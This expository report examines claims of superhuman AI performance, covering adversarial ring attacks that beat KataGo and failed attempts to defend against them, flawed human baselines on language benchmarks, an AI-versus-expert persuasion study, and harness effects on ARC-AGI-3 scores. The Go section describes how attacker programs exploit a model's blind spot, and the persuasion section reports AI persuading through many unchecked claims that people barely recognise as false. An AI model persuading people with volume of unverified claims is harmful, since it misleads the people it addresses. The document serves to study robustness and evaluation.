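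Yet the attacker plays Go badly. One member of the team, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it on an internet Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its opening moves are poor, and its one trap fails against people because they notice that the ring is in danger. During those games it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which was the wrong model of them, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much.

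A win rate of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo, which was itself hundreds of points above the best human. The attacker should then almost never lose to a person, yet it loses to beginners. The results are not transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of Elo ratings can describe them with a single number for each player.

A human can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. With no computer help during play, he then won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program on the same Go server. Someone outside the team was running it. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won six of nine games against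 the program Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

Pelrine's wins show that the attack requires neither exact sequences of moves that only a computer could find nor unusual access to KataGo's network. He built the ring slowly, secured enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring would decide the game, and closed the trap before the program responded.

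### Attempts to repair the weakness

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to remove a weakness that an amateur can understand in a few minutes, and trained new attackers against each defense. Their group included several members of the original team.

KataGo's developer had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, a small share of the program's practice games began from positions with a ring in danger. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but attackers with further training could beat the new networks. One of them used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

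For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker when allowed some search. But it didn't learn to resist ring attacks in general, and the ninth attacker still beat the final version with a slightly different ring. The training also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

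The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and might have trouble with a ring that stretches across a large area. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals, but it was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

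The table gives results from Tseng and colleagues at 65,536 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. The last column compares the computing used to train each attacker, including the earlier versions it was built from, with the computing used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
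| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 network had practised on more ring positions than the December network, yet it lost more often, probably because it faced a different and better attacker. An attacker's low win rate may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right attack yet. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the attacker had far more training than its victim, although most of that training was against KataGo.

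The defences did have some effect. Two new attackers that won 81% and 91% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won about 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any single fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds.

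Ju and colleagues made some progress with a different network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers, which cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the nine rounds of training showed that a program's success against a known attacker can reveal little about how it will do against the next one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which a program fails and doesn't require training an attacker. The newest KataGo network in Tseng and colleagues' experiments dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for the current program.

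### Average and worst opponents

These results limit the claim that KataGo is superhuman but don't overturn it. Let w(o) be the program's chance of beating opponent o, and q(o) the share of its games played against that opponent. Its average performance is the sum of q(o)w(o) over all opponents, and its worst-case performance is the smallest w(o). If one opponent in 10,000 uses the ring attack and wins 97% of the time, the program's average performance falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, but its worst-case performance is 3%.

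Ordinary games can therefore leave such a weakness undiscovered for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their attacker did. A confidence interval from a long run of wins would not have revealed it, because such an interval is valid only if future opponents are like past ones.

People have weaknesses too. Chess professionals prepare openings against particular opponents, and Lee made mistakes under time pressure. Nobody can freeze Lee at one moment of his career and play a million games against him, as the attacker in effect did with KataGo. If someone could, they might find a strange way of playing that beat him every time, so we can't say that humans have no such weaknesses.

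But this reply doesn't put the two on equal terms. Pelrine needed only the idea to beat JBXKata005, not a frozen copy or a million games. Professionals have spent centuries looking for ideas that would beat other professionals, yet no known trick lets a beginner do it reliably. A professional who lost one ring would also watch for the next, whereas KataGo was still losing to variations after more than a year of training on practice positions. If the claim is about a fixed version of a program, its inability to learn is one of the conditions, so it is fair to compare it with a person who can learn during a match.

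Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do substantially better, for reasons that person understood. An all-knowing observer chooses when the human steps in, but the human gets no hindsight. A weakness that people share doesn't count against the system, because the human would make the same mistake. Every Go program they tested failed this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring almost every time.

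The observer makes human-robustness a demanding standard. A human who had to decide when to step in would usually make KataGo's play worse, because KataGo is right far more often. The standard is therefore too strict for the claim that a program plays better Go than professionals, which its ordinary games already support. It is the right standard for the claim that the program can replace a professional against any opponent, including one who has studied its mistakes.

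## Language tests and how human baselines are made

A claim of superhuman performance on a language test, unlike one in Go, is only as reliable as the human baseline used for comparison.

The best-documented case is SuperGLUE, a set of English reading and reasoning tasks. It followed an easier set called GLUE, on which the best system had passed the human score by July 2019, 88.4 to 87.1, about a year after GLUE came out. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, reported that people scored nearly 20 points higher than their best system on the new tasks, and they expected the gap to be hard to close. By 2023, human scores ranked eighth on SuperGLUE's public leaderboard and 30th on the one for SQuAD2.0, a popular reading test. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), examined where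 these human scores came from and concluded that the claims of superhuman performance had no adequate basis.

### Who took the tests

SuperGLUE has eight main tasks and two diagnostic ones. To measure human performance on six of the ten, its developers hired crowdworkers at $23.75 an hour through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. Workers practised on 30 examples of a task, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the test questions. Five workers answered each of about 100 randomly chosen test questions, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

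The human scores for the other four tasks came from earlier papers, which had used different methods. For RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, five workers voted on each of 500 questions and earned about $17 an hour. For MultiRC, a reading test, four native speakers voted on the answers for unknown pay. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, four people each answered 100 questions, and the human score is the average of their scores. For ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a news story, 2,257 crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

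Each SQuAD question is about a Wikipedia article, and the answer is a stretch of text from it. In the first version, at least three paid workers answered each question. The researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others' as the correct answers. The workers earned $9 an hour, and the instructions advised them to do five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. SQuAD2.0 added questions that the text doesn't answer. It collected about five answers per question, took a majority vote, and paid $10.50 an hour for roughly a minute per question.

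The best systems beat the human scores by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. These figures count only exact matches, so someone who marks "in 1925" when the others marked "1925" gets no credit. The human score on the first version therefore partly measures how often two people choose the same words, and Tedeschi and colleagues think it is probably too low.

### Six wins out of ten

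The table compares the human score on each SuperGLUE task with the best score among the five leading systems in 2023, using figures from Tedeschi and colleagues.

| Task | What it asks | Questions people took | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a passage | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Is the speaker committed to a statement? | 100 of 250 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
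| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer true or false | 166 of 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 10,000 of 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same meaning twice? | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 146 of 146 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
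| AX-b | A broad diagnostic version of RTE | 100 of 1,104 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| AX-g | Does changing a pronoun's gender change the answer? | 100 of 356 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

The systems lead on six tasks, but on most of the ten they answered many more questions than people did. BoolQ is the most extreme case, since people saw only 3% of the test. If a group gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

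SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.89 × 0.11/100) ≈ 0.031.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the human score, from 83 to 95, and includes the best system's 92.4. The system's score is much more precise because it comes from 3,245 questions. Allowing for both uncertainties, a gap of at least 3.4 points in either direction would occur about 28% of the time if people and the system were equally good. With the same scores, people would have needed to answer about 350 questions for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Scoring the system on the same 100 questions would also have helped, because an unusually hard selection would then have lowered both scores.

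Small samples can't explain all of the systems' wins. The two largest leads are on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where the table shows that people took the whole test. However, the SuperGLUE paper says that the human score on MultiRC came from an earlier, smaller release of the test, so people and systems may not have answered the same questions. On RTE, the best system scores just above the interval for people, which runs from 91.5 to 95.7.

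The win on AX-g means very little. The score is the percentage of sentence pairs for which the system's answer stays the same when "he" and "she" are swapped. As Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out, a system that always gives the same answer scores 100. The system with the perfect score also got −0.4 on AX-b, where guessing would give 0, so it may well have been giving nearly the same answer throughout. The other four leading systems all scored below people on AX-g. That leaves five wins. The lead on BoolQ is within the margin of error, and the lead on CB probably is too.

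### Pay, votes and wrong answers

Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that poor pay made some workers less careful. They think pay of $3.60 an hour could be one reason for the large gap on ReCoRD, and that the unknown pay on MultiRC might help explain the low human score there. This is plausible, but nobody reran the tests at a higher rate. Poor pay also can't account for the results on BoolQ or CB, where workers earned the most.

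Human baselines also depend on how researchers combine people's answers. A majority vote usually scores higher than the individual voters do. Five workers who are each right 80% of the time would reach 94% if their mistakes were independent. WiC used averages and most of the other tasks used votes, so "human performance" meant a typical individual's score on WiC but a small group's score on most other tasks. Voting raises the score that systems have to beat, which makes up for some of the disadvantages people had elsewhere.

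Some of the official answers are wrong. One BoolQ question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, although the passage describes shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo. For a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key lists "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another MultiRC question asks how old an art collector was when he died. The passage gives his age as 81, but the key lists "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as incorrect.

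Other questions have no clear answer. WiC relies on the assumption that example sentences from dictionaries and similar resources make a word's meanings easy to tell apart. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 people tried six of its questions. In one, they had to decide whether "fall" means the same thing in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces". The official answer is yes, but 17 people said no and seven said yes. The majority agreed with the official answer on only three of the six questions, and individual answers matched it 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The six questions weren't a random sample of the 1,400 in the test, so this doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the human score of 80 on WiC partly reflects disagreement about word meanings rather than mistakes.

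The other faults on the list concern missing information and the tests themselves. Papers often left out how many people took part, where they came from or what instructions they received. Test sets mix easy and hard questions in unknown proportions, which makes an overall percentage hard to interpret. Leaderboards can also only use answers a computer can mark, so they leave out much of what people do with language.

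### Beating people by learning the mistakes

Wrong answers in the key hurt people more than systems, because a system can learn to reproduce them. Suppose that a share e of the official answers are wrong. A person who always gives the true answer scores 1 − e. A system that gets a share a of the sound questions right, and gives the wrong official answer on a share r of the faulty ones, scores

(1 − e)a + er.

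If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a person who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A system that gets 95% of the questions right where the official answer is correct, and matches 60% of the wrong official answers, scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5%. The system ranks above the person on the leaderboard even though it is worse at the task.

This works only if the errors follow a pattern. If the answer key were wrong at random, a system could do no better than give the true answer every time. But the training questions usually come from the same source as the test questions, so the same patterns appear in both. In CB, according to Tedeschi and colleagues, the official answer is usually "true" if the statement appears word for word in the text and "false" if a phrase like "I don't think" comes before it. Someone who says "I don't think they should abolish it" hasn't quite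 said that they shouldn't, so a careful reader may lose a point that a system gains by following the pattern.

The best evidence that systems learned such quirks comes from a 2019 study of GLUE by Nangia and Bowman, which Tedeschi and colleagues describe. Nangia and Bowman looked separately at the questions on which all five human annotators agreed. Removing the disputed questions shifted the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average. On some tasks, the systems scored lower on the agreed questions than on the full test. Systems that understood the text should have done at least as well on the agreed questions, which should be clearer, so the lower scores suggest that they may have been picking up points on faulty questions.

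Related studies found that systems could often do well without the skill a test was meant to measure. In several datasets that ask whether one sentence follows from another, a model did surprisingly well after seeing only the second sentence. It could rely on single words such as negations, which crowdworkers tended to use when writing false sentences. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, came close to human accuracy on a test of this kind but fell to chance or below on new questions where such patterns no longer helped. Another model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor its answer was in its training data.

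None of this shows how much of the lead on any SuperGLUE task came from learned errors. To measure that, someone would have to correct the answer key and score the systems and the people again. Tedeschi and colleagues say the evidence shows neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better.

Their recommendations include training and paying human test-takers better, replacing test questions regularly, and publishing each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score. They also want a system to explain its answers before anyone calls it superhuman. That requirement seems too strict for a claim about performance, though explanations could help show whether the system had relied on shortcuts.

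### Translation, sentence by sentence

The choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of human baseline. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested Microsoft's newest system on news stories from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They reported that its translations were as good as professionals' and significantly better than those of non-professional crowdworkers.

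A claim of parity in translation usually means that the judges' scores showed no reliable difference between the human and machine translations. An insensitive test makes this result easier to get, because judges who miss errors will rate two translations as equally good. Careless judges can therefore hide a skilled human translator's advantage, much as careless test-takers could make people look worse than they were on SuperGLUE.

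Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim again in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators compare human and machine translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators favoured the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents, and the finding of parity no longer held.

Judges can miss translation errors when they rate sentences separately instead of reading the whole document. Chinese often leaves out pronouns, so a translator has to work out from earlier sentences whether a minister is "he" or "she". Suppose a system guesses "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next. Each sentence reads well alone, so a judge can see the mistake only by reading both. The same is true if the system translates a company's name in two different ways. A system could therefore match professionals at translating sentences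 and still be worse at translating news stories, which is what readers need.

### What a human baseline should report

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave one and 305 that didn't. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing baselines and wrote a checklist for making and reporting them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which relies heavily on their work, repeats several of their concerns. Samples are often too small to give a stable score. Researchers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which can make the scores harder to compare. Some developers claim that a model is "above human average" without explaining which humans they mean. Wei and colleagues recommend a power calculation,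 which works out before the test how many people researchers need to detect a difference of a given size.

STREAM turns these concerns into rules for the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Each rule has a minimum version and a stricter one that earns full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
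| Results | Suitable summary scores, such as the mean | Margins of error, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How researchers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |
| No baseline: reason | Why one is impossible or uninformative | Details that support the reason |
| No baseline: substitute | Another reference point, such as a stronger model | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

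If each new model only has to look no worse than an earlier one, as in the last row, the standard can rise with the models without anyone noticing how capable they have become. STREAM calls this a ratcheting effect and suggests that having a panel of experts agree in advance on which scores would worry them may give a better reference point.

The rules would have exposed several of SuperGLUE's problems, including the unknown pay and the different test sets. But they cover only how a baseline is reported, so a company could follow all of them and still use a poor one. STREAM also notes that poorly motivated experts can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so a low baseline can distort safety decisions as well as claims of superhuman performance.

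*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM's full list of recommended details, which covers much more than baselines. All three developers included some of the details, but they reported many inconsistently, and a few didn't appear in any of the reports.

### Performance and competence

Even a well-documented score may not reflect what a person or a system is capable of. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. As Ying and colleagues summarise his argument, the two can differ because researchers give the test to humans and machines in different ways. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, for example, that people, unlike algorithms, get tired. A model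 may lose the point on a question it can answer because it used the wrong format.

Firestone proposes putting the same constraints on humans and machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as DeepMind did when it restricted AlphaStar's camera and speed of action, or give people the machine's limits. WiC did the latter by withholding dictionary definitions from its human test-takers, to make their situation more like that of a system that learns without labelled examples. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same tools, instructions, worked examples and response format.

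Humans and AI systems probably can't be tested under fully equal conditions. Crowdworkers practised on 30 BoolQ examples, while systems could train on 9,427. But the workers had spent their whole lives using language, and it isn't obvious how many examples that is worth. Researchers can still match one constraint at a time and see how much the result changes.

How closely the test conditions for people and machines must match depends on the claim. The claim that a system beats a particular group of people when it can answer instantly and they can't is about performance, and the difference in speed is one of its conditions. The same difference could undermine a claim that the system is better at arguing, because that claim is about competence.

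### Persuasion against expert opponents

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of claim in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and they put much more effort into the human baseline than SuperGLUE's developers had. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. They registered their plans before collecting data.

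In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They had instructions to use facts and information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

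The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowdworkers to champion debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. The table gives the change in agreement compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

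| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The size of AI's lead depends on the reference group, but AI leads in every case. All four intervals are well above zero, unlike the interval for the BoolQ gap. AI was also more likely to reverse people's views. Among participants who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

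Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how well each of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

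Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made much more difference. Before coaching, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation doesn't prove that making more claims caused the difference, because the restriction also changed length and speed. The claims also didn't have to be true, since the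 number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

Whether this AI is a superhuman persuader depends on the conditions of the comparison. It clearly outperformed these experts in text chat with no limit on length or speed. Those conditions are the relevant ones for most practical purposes, since a campaign using a chatbot has no reason to slow it down. The experiment gives no evidence that the AI argues better than a champion debater word for word, although matching one is still impressive.

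Some of the conditions made the task harder for people. The software stopped them from pasting in text, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but also ruled out the prepared paragraphs a real campaigner could use. It also stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. Competitive debating is spoken, so typing to a stranger wasn't quite what the debaters had trained for.

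The evidence that the AI is more persuasive than every human is weaker. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the AI's average. But most persuaders had fewer than 20 conversations each, too few to measure one person's skill well, and the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. So the study found no sign of a person who beats the AI, but it could have missed an exceptional one. The researchers say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people who already know and trust each other.

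The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. A pound that someone has just received is easy to give away, so the result may not apply to larger or regular donations.

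In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants from the fourth experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

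## Tests of expert knowledge and general competence

Hackenburg and colleagues gave people and AI systems the same task in the same months. Claims of expert-level or general ability usually rest on tests with a weaker human baseline, or sometimes none.

### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 by paying specialists to write biology, physics and chemistry questions that a clever outsider couldn't answer with a search engine. Other experts, who had a doctorate in the question's field or were studying for one, then tried the questions, as did non-experts with the same level of education in a different field. The non-experts could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. They got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding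 mistakes they later recognised, and that the best model of the time got 39%.

For the 198-question Diamond subset of GPQA, Rein and colleagues mostly picked questions that both of the experts who checked them had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had missed. On this subset the same experts score 81% and the same non-experts 22%, which is worse than guessing. Neither figure is a fair baseline, because Rein and colleagues used those same answers to select the questions. Most comparisons use a figure of about 70%, which comes from a different group. In 2024 OpenAI gave the Diamond questions to newly recruited people with doctorates, who averaged 69.7%, but the company published little about who they were.

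The leading systems have outscored both groups of experts. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, lists company-reported scores of 93.8% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a difference of about one question. Their lead of more than 20 points over OpenAI's experts is too large to be sampling error. According to Margondai and colleagues, an audit by the research institute Epoch AI found the large majority of Diamond questions valid. GPQA therefore supports the claim that these systems answer hard multiple-choice science questions better than the average person with a doctorate in the field. It can't show much more, because a system at 93.8% has only 12 questions left to gain, and some of those may be faulty.

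### An exam that nobody has sat

Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder knowledge test from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from over 500 institutions competed for $500,000 in prizes, and the resulting 2,500 questions cover more than 100 subjects. One example given by Riemer and Peter (2026) is how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in a hummingbird. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score listed by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images.

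There is no measured human score for the whole exam, so we have to imagine one. Suppose that it has 100 subjects of equal size, and that a specialist can answer 80% of the questions in her own subject and 5% of the rest. Her total is

0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.75,

or about 6%. A system that scores 55% has nine times her total. But if it scores 55% in every subject, it also loses to the local specialist in all 100 of them. And the people who wrote the questions, working together, would presumably score close to 100%. The same 55% is far above any one person and far below the authors as a group.

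The score is even harder to interpret because the developers accepted a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. A contestant would score zero on a quiz made up only of questions she had missed, however much she knew. The very low early scores therefore didn't show that models knew less than people. The rise since then shows progress on questions that earlier models got wrong, but it doesn't show that models have reached any human level of performance.

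Nobody knows what a perfect score would be, either. Scale AI says on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page that it removed errors reported through a bounty scheme and questions that were easy to look up. But Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that later outside analyses raised concerns about ambiguous and otherwise unsound questions in the final version.

### Two baselines from one panel

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, tested more than 400 untrained members of the public in 2025 for the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

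Test-takers averaged 60%. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, also states that at least two people solved every puzzle, with between two and ten people attempting each one. Both figures can be true because different people fail on different puzzles. If eight people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will succeed with probability

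1 − 0.4⁸ − 8 × 0.6 × 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.99.

The foundation also discarded puzzles that too few people could solve. The 100% therefore reflects how the puzzles were selected, and even the best individual could have scored far lower.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That is 36 points above the average test-taker and 4 points below the panel as a whole. "Humans solve 100% of the tasks" is true of the panel, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system is still behind people in general.

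The systems may also have trained on similar puzzles, whereas the test-takers were new to them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, the foundation says it believes that recent models have trained on large numbers of such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and train on the correct ones. After millions of these, little in the real test would be new to it. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given a puzzle as grids of digits and called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

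### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If it completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

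S = (h/a)²,

so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human figure, where the score would be 4%. A very efficient system can earn slightly more than full marks on one level, but never more than 100% for a game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15, so a system that completes the first three with twice the baseline's actions gets

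(1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25 = 0.10,

or 10% for the game. The total is the average over all the games.

The baseline h is the middle result among the people who completed the level, for example the third-best of five. Excluding people who got stuck makes the baseline stricter than an average over everyone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. A system could therefore beat the average tester with a score of about 50%.

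When the test came out, the best score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, particularly how much of its own thinking the model could keep.

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next unless the software around it, called a harness, sends the earlier material back. The foundation's Standard harness sends back the notes that the model wrote, but the hidden reasoning behind them is lost after each move. OpenAI also found in July that this harness dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the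 hidden reasoning from move to move and, when the record gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary. The table shows some results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and its reasoning turned off than at maximum reasoning without the adapter. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

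The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other because it treats every company's model alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. For comparing a model with people, though, the adapter seems fairer, because the human testers had no notepad but could still remember after each move what they had been thinking.

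This defence covers only general features like memory, but researchers can also write a harness for particular games. When the foundation tried one with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the skill behind the higher score came from the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder, Chollet has accepted that companies may use different settings if they clearly report those settings and the cost.

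OpenAI said in its launch material that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize largely agreed. At the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Other companies had caught up by 20 November, when ARC Prize listed 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, along with 100% for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't include the harness used, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run.

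Harness effects also occur outside games. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build working AI tools for a business. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' own harness and 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's coding program. Codex wasn't subject to the same budget limits, so the model's familiarity with Codex may explain only part of the gap.

### Measuring ability in hours

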